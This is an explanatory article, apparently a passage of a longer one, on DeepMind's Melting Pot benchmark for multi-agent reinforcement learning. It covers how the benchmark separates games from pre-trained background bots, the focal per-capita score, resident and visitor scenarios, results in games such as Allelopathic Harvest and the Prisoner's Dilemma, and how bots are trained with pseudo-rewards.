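# Focal and background populations in Melting Pot, a test of how learning agents cope with unfamiliar co-players

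## How the protocol separates the game from the co-players

Melting Pot is a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. DeepMind released it in July 2021 and released a much larger second version in 2022. The benchmark measures how well a group of trained agents copes when some of the other players are agents it has never encountered. Its games are small two-dimensional worlds in which two to sixteen players gather apples, cook, claim territory or fight over a flag. DeepMind trained the unfamiliar players in advance, and researchers who take the test may not train their own agents against them.

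Researchers usually train agents of this kind by letting them play one another, and then report how much reward the group earns. That number can mislead because each agent is part of every other agent's surroundings. Suppose two agents share a narrow kitchen and both have learned to keep left. They earn a lot together, but their score doesn't show that either one would get in the way of a partner that kept right. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn of agents that become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior", which means they adapt so closely to their training partners that their skill does not carry over to anyone else.

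*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, compared ordinary agents with prosocial variants, which train on the group's average reward instead of their own. In two coordination games, and for two of the three learning algorithms, the prosocial agents earned about as much in training as the ordinary ones, but with unfamiliar players they fell closer to the level of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, and uncooperative players exploited them. More recently, *PopGen* (2026), a paper on generating varied training partners, reports that agents trained by self-play (meeting only members of their own population) earned zero reward with their worst held-out partners in two test environments, one of them the cooking game Overcooked. A worst case is a harsh measure, but training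 scores would not have shown this failure.

Testing a strategy on strangers is an old idea. In the tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in 1984, researchers submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program scored points by playing against programs that other people had written. Later, the teams that built learning agents for Capture the Flag, Dota and StarCraft II tested them against held-out opponents to check that their skill was general, and went on to beat human professionals. In 2020, Hu and colleagues studied the cooperative version of this problem, called zero-shot coordination. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that agents must coordinate with partners that trained independently of them. Researchers in this area still use Melting Pot. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026)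 tests its method on one of the benchmark's games, along with versions of Overcooked and a game called Burrito.

Leibo and colleagues found no standing test set, like the held-out images of the ImageNet challenge, that covered many kinds of game and that any group could use to compare methods. Such sets are hard to build in ordinary reinforcement learning because each new test environment takes roughly as much work as designing a new computer game. With several agents, it is easier to create a new task by keeping the game and changing the other players.

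### A world with nobody in it

To test agents with unfamiliar co-players, Melting Pot has to treat the game and its players separately. DeepMind calls the game without its players the substrate, which consists of the map, objects, rules and rewards.

Formally, a substrate is a partially observable general-sum Markov game for *N* players. At every step the world is in some state, which includes the positions of the apples, walls and players. Each player chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, and each player receives its own reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions just taken. "General-sum" means that the rewards need not cancel out, so the players' interests may clash, coincide or do some of both. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state. In most substrates it sees a window of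 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of it, one behind and five columns to either side, which reaches the agent as a colour image 88 pixels wide. The agent is not given the rules and has to learn them by playing.

A player slot stays empty until a policy fills it. A policy takes everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode and returns a probability for each possible next action. Policies do not transfer between substrates, because the images and the available actions can differ.

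In *Chicken in the Matrix*, one of the 2021 substrates, an agent's best choice depends on its co-players. Eight players walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for "dove", or red tokens, which stand for "hawk". When one player hits another with a beam, the game compares what the two have collected and rewards them according to the classic game of Chicken. Two doves get 3 each, and two hawks get nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. An agent therefore does better collecting red tokens among doves and green tokens among hawks.

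The other half of the protocol supplies the co-players. Leibo and colleagues summarize the design in an equation: "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The background population is a set of pre-trained bots that the agents under test have never encountered. The agents under test form the focal population, and those that play in a given episode are called its focal players. A scenario, which is used only for testing, is a substrate with bots in some of its player slots and a fixed number of slots left open for focal players.

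A bot does not learn during the test, so its policy is fixed and can be treated as part of the game's rules. For the focal players, a bot that harvests greedily is as much a feature of the environment as the rate at which apples regrow. If *m* of the *N* slots are focal, the *N*-player substrate with its bots is equivalent to a new game for *m* players. Every new set of bots therefore produces a new environment without anybody drawing a new map.

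### From training to a score

A research team starts with a learning method and a substrate. It may run the substrate as often as it likes, but it cannot train with the bots. Training produces the focal population, formally defined as a probability distribution over policies. In its 2021 baseline runs, DeepMind took each game with *N* slots and trained *N* agents together for a billion steps each. Every agent played in every episode, in a randomly chosen slot. The focal population was those *N* agents, each with equal probability.

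At test time, the scenario fixes which slots are focal. The evaluator fills each of these slots by drawing a policy independently from the focal population. Agapiou and colleagues drew with replacement, so a single agent could occupy two or three slots in the same episode, which it never did in training. Bots drawn from the background population take the remaining slots. According to Google DeepMind's instructions for adding a scenario, an entry needs only the name of a substrate, the number of focal players (four in the sample entry), the number of bots (three) and a list of bots to draw from.

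The test is zero-shot, so the focal agents get no further training on the new situation. The protocol still allows them to adapt, but only within an episode (1,000 steps in most of the 2021 games) and using what they learned before the test. A policy takes the agent's own history as input, and all of the baseline agents had networks with a memory component, so an agent could in principle watch a bot for the first hundred steps and treat it differently afterwards.

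The result is one number, the focal per-capita return: the mean total reward of the focal players, with the bots left out. To write it down, Leibo and colleagues mark each slot with a 1 if a focal player holds it and a 0 if a bot does. The marks form a vector $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$, and the score is

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[ R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) \right]$$

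Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate, $f$ the focal population, $g$ the background population and $m$ the number of ones in the vector. $R_i$ is player $i$'s expected total reward when the policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ fill the slots. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policies drawn for each slot $i$, which come from $f$ if $c_i = 1$ and from $g$ if $c_i = 0$. Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots' rewards, and dividing by $m$ gives the mean over the focal players.

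Take an invented episode with four players, of whom the third is a bot, so that $\mathbf{c} = (1, 1, 0, 1)$ and $m = 3$. The players finish with 12, 6, 30 and 9 points. The focal per-capita return for the episode is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 12 + 1 \cdot 6 + 0 \cdot 30 + 1 \cdot 9}{3} = \frac{27}{3} = 9$$

The score excludes the bot's 30 points, so it would still be 9 if the bot had earned nothing. Including them would give a mean of 14.25 over all four players. A real evaluation averages the score over many episodes, each with fresh draws.

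The score leaves out the bots because a total over all players would be useless as a common measure, as Agapiou and colleagues point out. In some substrates one side's gain is the other side's loss, so that total is always zero. But focal players can then raise their score at the bots' expense, and anyone who cares about that has to measure the bots' returns separately. The mean also doesn't reflect how points are divided among the focal players. If they had finished with 27, 0 and 0 points in the example, the score would still be 9.

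### Residents and visitors

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to explain why a benchmark should vary the number of slots that go to bots. The company cannot know beforehand whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or make up most of the traffic. Their share may even change from one day to the next, for instance when a competitor recalls its cars, so a fleet that drives well at only one share is of little use.

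Melting Pot therefore sorts its scenarios by head count. In resident mode the focal players outnumber the bots. In visitor mode the bots outnumber the focal players. Where the numbers are equal, the scenario descriptions of 2021 speak of half-and-half mode. *Chicken in the Matrix* has scenarios of every kind, all on the same map with the same payoffs:

| What the bots do | Focal players | Bots | Mode | What pays for the focal players |
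|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play dove | 1 | 7 | Visitor | Play hawk |
| Play dove until a partner plays hawk, then try to play hawk against everyone | 2 | 6 | Visitor | Probably dove until shortly before the end, then hawk |
| Play hawk | 5 | 3 | Resident | Never let a hawk meet a hawk |
| Mostly play hawk or mostly play dove, drawn at random | 4 | 4 | Half-and-half | Watch what a partner collects and choose accordingly |

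A resident scenario usually tests whether the cooperation a population has developed survives a few outsiders who do not share its habits. A visitor scenario often tests whether a newcomer can learn and follow the local convention. The table shows that these are only tendencies. The lone visitor among doves earns most by acting differently from everyone around it, while the two visitors among the retaliating bots do best by following the local convention for nearly the whole episode. Both are visitor scenarios, but that label only identifies which group is in the majority, so one has to look at the bots to find out which skill is being tested.

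In the team game *Capture the Flag*, four focal players may face a team of four bots, so each focal player has familiar teammates and unfamiliar opponents. In the visitor version, a single focal player joins a team of bots against other bots and has to cooperate with partners it has never seen, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. The rules and map are the same in both versions, but an agent could do well in one and very badly in the other.

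### What independent draws do to specialists

The rule that each focal slot gets its own independent draw determines which kinds of population can score well. Suppose eight agents learn a game with eight jobs, and each agent masters exactly one of them. In training all eight are always present, and the team works well. In an eight-player episode with independent draws, the chance that every specialist appears exactly once is 8! divided by 8⁸, or about 0.24 per cent. In all other episodes, at least one job has nobody to do it, and at least two agents get in each other's way doing the same job. When bots take some of the slots, the eight specialists can never all be present.

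Leibo and colleagues intend this, writing that their definition of a population "deliberately penalizes heterogeneous specialization", because a training method that cannot control who plays with whom cannot assign agents fixed jobs. Agents may still divide the work if they decide who does what during play, as when one sees that nobody is cleaning and goes to clean. A population can also rely on redundancy. If half of its agents do one job and half do another, four agents drawn independently will leave one of the jobs undone only one time in eight.

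That arithmetic may help to explain an odd result among the 2021 baselines. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, the OPRE algorithm did well in training and in the scenarios with bots, but scored poorly in an extra test where copies of a single policy fill every slot. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of its agents had become specialists that relied on others to behave in a particular way. Evidently, these specialists could still do well when players were drawn independently. The penalty for specialization therefore falls from severe to mild as the population goes from one of each specialist to several.

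The protocol suits situations like the car example. A manufacturer does not choose which of its cars arrive at a junction together, so a fleet in which one model only ever yields and another only ever goes first would be dangerous. The protocol is a less natural fit for a team whose coach picks the line-up. Plenty of good teams have fixed positions, and a surgeon is not a worse surgeon for being unable to give the anaesthetic, so a low score on Melting Pot would not be a fair measure of such a team.

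### Anything goes in training

DeepMind specifies the test strictly but leaves training almost entirely free. Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" in training, except that nobody may train on the test scenarios. They do not want the benchmark to limit researchers' inventiveness, and they argue that a strict common test makes further restrictions unnecessary.

Developers have wide freedom during training. They may give agents information that no player would have in a real episode, such as the other players' rewards and observations. Many methods use such information to help a network learn and then do without it when the agent acts. The protocol needs no rule against this, because the scenarios do not provide the information and an agent that still depends on it at test time will do badly. Developers may also change the rewards, or train odd and hostile partners for their agents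 to practise with. This is useful because, as Leibo and colleagues note, a population trained only by self-play will do well in a scenario only if that self-play has already explored behaviour similar to the bots'. For example, a population that has converged on playing dove has had little practice with hawks.

However, nothing technical enforces the single prohibition. DeepMind has released the scenarios openly, with the bots included as saved networks. Its own researchers trained some agents directly on individual test scenarios to roughly estimate the highest score attainable there. A test can also influence a method's development in subtler ways, for example when a team tries many settings and keeps whichever does best on the scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues say that they did not use the generalization scores to tune their baselines. They did tune partly on how well agents performed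 when trained directly on a scenario, which is a slight contact with the test material, though only the settings carried over and not the learned behaviour. Readers of a Melting Pot score have to trust that its developers kept at least that much distance.

### Roles, and a suite more than twice the size

The 2021 protocol assumed that all players in a game received the same kind of observation and had the same set of actions. Some games fit this assumption poorly. In *Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix*, two players gain only if they settle on the same composer, but half of the players gain more from Bach and the other half more from Stravinsky. Version 2.0 allows for such differences by giving each player a role, which determines what it can observe and do. The roles in this game are "bach fan" and "stravinsky fan".

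To support roles, Agapiou and colleagues replace the single fixed game with a substrate factory, a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with one player for each entry. Each factory accepts lists between a minimum and a maximum length. Developers can call it with any list it accepts, so they can prepare agents for every role. For the test, they submit a population of policies sorted by role, and the evaluator fills each focal slot by drawing from the policies for that role. The bots get their roles in the same way. The score is still the focal per-capita return. Under the rules of the test, developers know only the factory during training. The list of roles, the number of focal players and the bots stay hidden until the test.

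Roles also let agents specialize safely within a role, because an agent trained as a Bach fan will only ever play as one. Agents are still penalized for any division of labour that they have invented among themselves and that the game's roles don't define, because they are drawn independently.

Over the same period, the suite grew from 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios, when Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues announced it in *Melting Pot* in July 2021, to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios in the 2022 report. Google DeepMind's project page now gives the number of scenarios as over 256. The games range from pure contests to games in which everyone's interests coincide, with a clear majority in between. The 2021 suite left out language-based games, turn-taking games, and games with realistic physics.

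Version 2.0.0 replaced every substrate, bot and scenario of the first version, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. Many names survived, among them *Clean Up* and *Allelopathic Harvest*, but a scenario with the same name and number in both versions may have different bots or a different number of focal players. Scores from 2021 and 2022 therefore come from different tests, even where the labels match.

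## Allelopathic Harvest, played as resident and as visitor

*Allelopathic Harvest* is a berry-farming game. Everybody gains if the group grows berries of a single colour, but players differ in which colour they like best. Raphael Köster and colleagues introduced the game in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), where 24 players tended 685 plants in five colours. Melting Pot uses a smaller version with sixteen players. In its 2021 scenarios, the agents under test are either fifteen residents joined by one stranger who plants the wrong colour, or four visitors among twelve such strangers.

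### Why a single colour pays

The field holds 348 berry plants, 116 each of red, green and blue, and every berry starts unripe. Players eat a ripe berry by walking over it. They can also fire a beam at an unripe berry to replant it in another colour. "Allelopathic" is a botanist's word for plants that suppress their neighbours, and here each colour holds back the other two. At every step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

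$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$$

where $b$ is the number of berries of its colour on the whole map.

If the berries are split equally among the three colours, $b$ is 116 and $p$ is 0.00058. When all 348 berries are unripe, about 0.20 of them ripen per step, or one every five steps, shared among sixteen players. If all 348 are the same colour, $p$ rises to 0.00174 and about 0.61 ripen per step, three times as many.

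Most of the gain from replanting the field in one colour comes late. For a field with $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ berries of the three colours, all unripe, the expected number that ripen per step is $5 \times 10^{-6}(b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2)$. Because the counts are squared, the first replanted berry adds almost nothing to this rate, while the one that completes a monoculture (a field of one colour) adds 347 times as much. Turning the whole field red takes 232 replantings, and the first half of them produce only a quarter of the total increase in ripening. Everyone benefits from faster ripening, including players who never plant, so each player is tempted to eat while others plant.

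Players' tastes add a second conflict. In the 2021 version, a focal player earns 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other. If the players ate every berry as soon as it ripened and shared the harvest equally, each would eat about 76 berries over a 2,000-step episode in a field of one colour, and about 25 in a field that nobody had replanted. A focal player would therefore earn about 151 from an all-red field, 76 from an all-green one and 34 from the untouched mixture. It would do best if everyone agreed on red, but would still do far better agreeing on green than leaving the field mixed.

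A player's avatar takes on the colour it last planted, so others can see what it has been doing. Eating may turn the avatar white, though this happens less often when one colour dominates the field. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), which uses a variant of the game to study punishment, explains that this exception keeps players who have done their share from looking like free riders when there is little left to replant. Players can also punish each other with a zapping beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps removes the target for another 25 and deducts 10 points from its score.

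### One green planter, or twelve

In the resident scenario of 2021, fifteen focal players who prefer red share the field with one bot that keeps replanting berries as green. Leibo and colleagues intended the residents to notice the bot and zap it before it planted too much. In the visitor scenario, four focal players who also prefer red join twelve green-planting bots. Four players cannot stop twelve bots, and if they keep planting red, they only slow the harvest for everyone, including themselves, so they should give up on red and go along with green.

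DeepMind tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and one designed for games with several agents, OPRE, along with a prosocial variant of each. It trained only one population of each per game, so small differences mean little, but some are large.

Five of the six populations earned between a quarter and nearly a half less with the green-planting bot among them than they had in training. The sixth, the ordinary V-MPO population, rose from 33.1 to 60.7. Its training score is almost exactly what the ripening formula gives for a field that nobody replants, which suggests that these agents hardly planted. If so, the bot helped them, because a field that is turning green ripens faster than an even mixture, and zapping the bot would have been a mistake. The scenario therefore tests the defence of a convention only in populations that have already established one.

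The visitor scores also need careful interpretation, because they don't distinguish following the local convention from leaving the planting to the bots. The ordinary populations earned between 125.5 and 140.3, not far below the 161.2 of the exploiter, an agent that DeepMind trained directly on the scenario. An equal share of an all-green field is worth only about 76 points, so the visitors must have eaten much more than their share. V-MPO agents, which seem not to have planted in training, scored 125.5 here, so a visitor can evidently do well without planting.

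The prosocial populations earned only 14.0 to 39.1 as visitors, although prosocial OPRE had the best training score. They may have kept planting red, the failure that Leibo and colleagues had in mind, or left too many berries for the bots, and the scores fit either explanation.

### Choosing bots by what they plant

In version 2.0 of the benchmark, eight of the sixteen players now prefer red by default and eight prefer green, so agents encounter the conflict over taste in training. In the test, only the way the bots settle that conflict is new to them.

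To get bots with firm habits, Agapiou and colleagues trained a wider set of agents and kept those with a stronger tendency to plant a certain colour. The learning algorithm was ACB, a new name for the benchmark's modified A3C. These bots play in three scenarios:

| Focal players | Bots | What the focal players should do |
|---|---|---|
| 4, all preferring red | 12 that tend to plant green | Accept green |
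| 4, all preferring red | 12 that tend to plant red | Carry on as they like |
| 14, mostly preferring red | 2 that tend to plant red or green | Punish planting that breaks their own convention |

The two visitor scenarios have the same map, number of players and focal players' tastes, and differ only in the colour that the bots favour. Agents that can only plant red should do well among red planters and badly among green ones, so the gap between the two scores is a better measure of their flexibility than either score alone. The 2021 suite had only the green version.

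If designers select bots by their behaviour, they do not have to write a reward that produces it. But they can only select from the behaviours that training happens to produce, and the scenario descriptions call the bots' tendency to plant a particular colour only "relatively increased". A bot's behaviour may also depend on its co-players, so an agent that planted green among its training partners might behave differently beside four players who keep planting red.

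In 2021, DeepMind ran candidate bots for 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected those that did not behave as intended. This check can catch a bot that stops behaving as intended around unfamiliar co-players, although ten episodes would not reveal much about rare situations.

### When a visitor should not conform

Fitting in raises a visitor's score in Allelopathic Harvest but lowers it in *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, as it did among the doves in Chicken. Eight players collect green tokens for "cooperate" or red tokens for "defect", and meet in pairs as they do in Chicken. In the 2021 version, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

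In one visitor scenario, a single focal player joins seven unconditional cooperators, bots that mostly collect "cooperate" tokens whatever anyone else does. As in the berry field, the bots have a clear convention and a large majority. But a visitor gets 3 from a meeting by following the convention and 4 by breaking it, so the best response (the policy that earns the most against a given set of co-players) is to defect, whereas among green planters it was to accept green.

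Residents face a different task when two bots of the same kind join six focal residents. If one resident defects against another, the pair earns 4 points in total instead of the 6 they would earn by cooperating. If a resident defects against a bot, the resident gets 4 points instead of 3, and the bot's loss doesn't affect the score. Residents therefore score highest by cooperating with each other and defecting against the bots. They can tell players apart by colour, but the colours change between episodes, so they have to work out which players are bots each time.

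As lone visitors among cooperators, ordinary agents earned between 21.3 and 30.9, while prosocial agents earned between 5.5 and 6.0. The ranking reversed when the agents were residents joined by two cooperators, with prosocial agents earning between 11.9 and 13.8 and ordinary agents about 10.8. Most meetings were then between members of the same population, and the prosocial agents had learned to cooperate with one another.

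A third scenario replaces the two cooperators with two unconditional defectors. The residents should avoid them and deal with one another, but no population managed this well. With two defectors among the eight players, the prosocial agents, which had earned around 20 in training, earned between 6.2 and 6.6, slightly less than the ordinary agents.

Version 2.0 raises the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 5. Agapiou and colleagues also add that the advice to defect assumes the visitor knows the bots will never retaliate. A focal player cannot know this at the start of an episode, and in other scenarios of the same game a single defection makes the bots defect for good. An agent that cooperates at first, and loses a few points by doing so, may therefore be behaving sensibly.

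They also mention that when seven bots all want "cooperate" tokens, the tokens run short, so a cooperative visitor struggles to collect any. If the 2021 map had the same shortage, it may help explain why prosocial visitors scored so badly among partners who never exploited them.

### Measuring what happens to the bots

Many people would object to a test that gives an agent a higher score for exploiting a partner who always cooperates. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, a visitor who defects against a cooperating bot scores one point more than it would by cooperating, and the bot scores three points less. The resident version is arguably worse, because the highest score goes to a group that treats its own members well and outsiders badly.

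Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures for the bots. One is the background per-capita return, the mean total reward of the bots. They suggest that harm to the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect people. The other measures how evenly the bots share what they earn. If there are $k$ bots with returns $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, it is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left| r_i^+ - r_j^+ \right|}{2k \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i^+}$$

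where $r_i^+$ is the return of bot $i$, or zero if that return is negative. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, so $Q$ is higher when the bots' returns are more equal.

If four bots finish with 30, 10, 0 and −20 points, the formula treats the last as 0, so the positive returns add up to 40. The differences between the bots, counted in both directions, add up to 200, so $Q = 1 - 200/320 = 0.375$. If all four had finished with 10 points, $Q$ would be 1. Leibo and colleagues say $Q$ is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives $1/k$ in that case, which is 0.25 for four bots. The lowest possible value therefore depends on the number of bots, so comparisons between scenarios of different sizes need care. $Q$ also misses some harm, since it doesn't change when a bot falls from 0 to −20.

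On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside ordinary ones. The main exceptions were the *Chemistry* and *Collaborative Cooking* games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and were poor partners for anyone. Prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal. In *Chicken in the Matrix*, they greatly raised the bots' mean return but made the returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial partner to exploit.

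These results show that the main score omits how agents affect others, which is important. Prosocial agents came last as visitors among the cooperators of the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet across the suite they were usually better for their co-players. The secondary measures don't fully answer the objection. They don't change the ranking by focal return, and Leibo and colleagues calculated them without the resident scenarios, which had too few bots for a reliable sample. The measures therefore don't cover the case in which six residents exploit two outsiders.

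### Prosocial populations among strangers

The two coordination games in which prosocial populations did well in training and badly with strangers were *Stag Hunt in the Matrix* and *Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix*. In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 4 each, a player who chooses "hare" always gets 2, and one who chooses "stag" against "hare" gets nothing. The table gives the focal per-capita returns for A3C and OPRE:

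| Setting | A3C | Prosocial A3C | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven stag players | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven hare players | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, one visitor among seven Bach players | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

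Leibo and colleagues' explanation, that uncooperative players exploited the prosocial agents, fits the hare players reasonably well. An agent that keeps choosing "stag" among them earns nothing, though "exploit" is a strong word when the hare player gets 2 either way. The explanation doesn't fit the seven stag players. They are fully cooperative, yet prosocial OPRE earned less than half as much among them as ordinary OPRE did. Leibo and colleagues note elsewhere that stag tokens can run out when players collect more than they need. A shortage would hurt agents that know only how to play stag, but we can't confirm this from the returns alone.

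The Bach players don't exploit anyone either. They only try to match their co-players, and the prosocial agents failed to match them. The ordinary agents may have succeeded partly by luck, because among seven Stravinsky players they earned only 1.7 (A3C) and 1.3 (OPRE), where an exploiter earned 6.5. They had probably settled on Bach in training and then met bots that also chose Bach. These results support the general finding that training scores don't predict scores with strangers, but the cause is less certain than the original explanation suggests.

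The result also comes from the 2021 version of Melting Pot. Agapiou and colleagues report that in version 2.0 prosocial agents performed best on both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, although ordinary agents still did better over the whole suite. By then the bots were new, Stag Hunt had gained scenarios in which the focal players are the majority, and both players left the map for a while after a meeting, instead of only the one with the smaller reward. The A3C and OPRE agents had also gained a component that rescales rewards during training. Nobody can say which of these changes helped the prosocial agents, but it would be wrong to cite the 2021 scores as evidence of a general weakness in prosocial training.

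### A population of copies

The 2021 suite has an extra test without bots, called universalization mode. The evaluator draws a single policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every player slot. Leibo and colleagues describe the test with the question "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?"

Having agents play with copies of themselves provides a check on exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary A3C agents earned 30.9 as visitors among cooperators, but only 7.1 with copies of themselves. Prosocial A3C agents earned 5.7 as visitors and 19.1 with copies. In Allelopathic Harvest, copies of a free rider have nobody to plant for them. Copies of the ordinary V-MPO agents earned 32.9, again about what an unplanted field yields.

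Its clearest use was in *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, where players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions going. Both cycles produce food and use up energy. Players can make new energy only by bringing together by-products from the two, so somebody has to run each cycle. The OPRE population earned 237.9 in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the scenarios with bots. When copies of one policy filled every slot, it earned 1.5.

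That is lower than one would expect if only some of the agents had specialized, as Leibo and colleagues conclude. If even one of the eight agents had been a generalist whose copies earned as much as the group did in training, the mean would have been about 30. A mean of 1.5 implies that almost none of the agents could do well with copies of itself. The same was true of the other algorithms, with V-MPO falling from 185.6 to 6.9 and A3C from 82.3 to 0.5, though both had coped with the bots.

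Even without specialization, copies of one agent may fail because they all make the same choice at the same moment, for example by crowding around one cycle and then all leaving it for the other. A low universalization score shows that a population depends on differences between its members, but a researcher has to watch the episodes to find out what those differences are.

Leibo and colleagues included universalization mode to diagnose failures. They did not regard it as a test of generalization, because developers can run it during training without access to the bots. Version 2.0 appears to have dropped it. Agapiou and colleagues describe only resident and visitor modes, and their scenario lists lack the universalization entries that most games had in 2021. Roles may be part of the reason. If copies of a policy trained only as a Bach fan filled every slot, some would have to play as Stravinsky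 fans, a role the policy was never meant to play. In games where all players have the same role, researchers can still run the test themselves.

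## Rock, paper, scissors and bots trained on pseudo-rewards

For the second version of Allelopathic Harvest, DeepMind trained many agents and kept those that happened to plant the right colour. More often, it first decides how a bot should behave, then gives the bot a pseudo-reward for behaving that way. The pseudo-reward is used only during training, where it adds to the game's own reward or replaces it. *Running with Scissors in the Matrix*, a two-player game based on rock, paper, scissors, is the simplest example because everyone knows how to beat an opponent who always plays rock.

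*OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game along with OPRE, one of the algorithms DeepMind later used for Melting Pot's baselines. Two players walk around a map scattered with rocks, papers and scissors, and pick up whatever they step on. Meetings work as they do in Chicken. In the 2019 version, the first meeting ended the episode.

Neither player can see the other's collection, and each sees only a small part of the map (five squares by five in Melting Pot). An agent can still learn a lot about what its opponent holds by following it or by noticing where items are missing. In the 2019 version, 18 of the 36 items lay in the same places in every episode, so an agent that had learned the map could tell from an empty square that its opponent had taken, say, a rock.

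### What one meeting pays

Each player starts with one item of each type, written (1, 1, 1) in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game turns a player's inventory into a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for the three choices. If $\rho_i$ is the number of items of type $i$, the probability of that choice is

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3}$$

Against an opponent with probabilities $w$, the player earns

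$$r = v^{T} A\, w, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the opponent earns $-r$. The matrix contains 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The result is what the player would earn on average if both drew one item blindly from their own bags.

Suppose a focal player has picked up five papers and holds (1, 6, 1), while a rock bot has picked up five rocks and holds (6, 1, 1). There are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs of items. The focal player wins 38 of them (36 with paper against rock), loses 13 and ties 13. It earns (38 − 13)/64 = 25/64, or about 0.39.

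If the focal player has picked up $n$ papers and the bot $m$ rocks, and neither has picked up anything else, the formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{n}{n+3} \cdot \frac{m}{m+3}$$

A player who has picked up nothing therefore earns 0, whatever its opponent holds. The reward for beating a bot that collects rocks also rises with each rock it picks up. Against an opponent that has picked up five papers, the bot loses about 0.16 if it has picked up one rock and 0.39 if it has picked up five.

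### From an idea to a bot

Leibo and colleagues divide the making of a bot into specification, training and quality control.

Specification means deciding what the bot should do and writing a reward for it. In 2019, a rock specialist received 10 points for every rock it picked up and lost 5 for any other item, on top of the game's own reward. Such a rule is easy to write because the simulator tracks everything that happens. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes the engine on which Melting Pot runs. A game's programmer can have the engine signal an "event" when a chosen condition occurs, such as one player zapping another. In Melting Pot, an event can also depend on who took part or where it happened. The designer only has to assign a reward value to the event, without writing a program to recognise rocks in images.

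The pseudo-reward also makes the bot's task much easier than a focal agent's. A rock bot earns 10 points as soon as it steps on a rock, whatever its opponent is doing. A focal agent sees only pixels and, unless its developers add other rewards, gets a single reward each time it meets an opponent. From that reward it has to learn that the items matter, that they beat one another in a circle, and that the best one to collect depends on what its opponent has collected, which it cannot see. Collecting paper might earn it 0.39 in one episode and lose it 0.39 in the next. During a test, the bot also sees only pixels, but it has already learned what to do.

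Training bots on pseudo-rewards is just as useful in games with more complicated rules. In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, DeepMind rewarded some bots only for making new energy and for food from one of the two cycles. Those bots ignore the other cycle, so the focal players have to run it.

In the second step, training, the designer also chooses the bot's training partners. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained fourteen agents together. Four specialized in rock, four in paper and four in scissors, and the last two received no pseudo-reward, "for robustness". Leibo and colleagues also trained specialists alongside what they call "free" bots, which learned from the ordinary reward. Free bots don't usually appear in the finished scenario. They prepare the specialists for the test, where a rock bot must keep playing rock against opponents it has never seen. A free bot learns from the same reward as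 a typical focal agent, so it is a reasonable stand-in for one.

In the third step, quality control, DeepMind tries each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with familiar and unfamiliar bots and rejects those that miss their target. This is a fairly light check, since a bot that lapses in an average of one episode out of twenty would still get through ten episodes without a lapse 60 per cent of the time, and through thirty about 21 per cent of the time. The check also covers only the bot's behaviour, so a bot can pass even if no agent that takes the test can find the scenario's intended solution.

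### Specialists, and bots that learned to beat them

DeepMind built five two-player scenarios from these bots in 2021. The opponent always plays rock in one, paper in another and scissors in a third. In the fourth, the opponent is one of these specialists, chosen at random. In the fifth, it is a "gullible" bot, which tries to counter whatever the other player collects.

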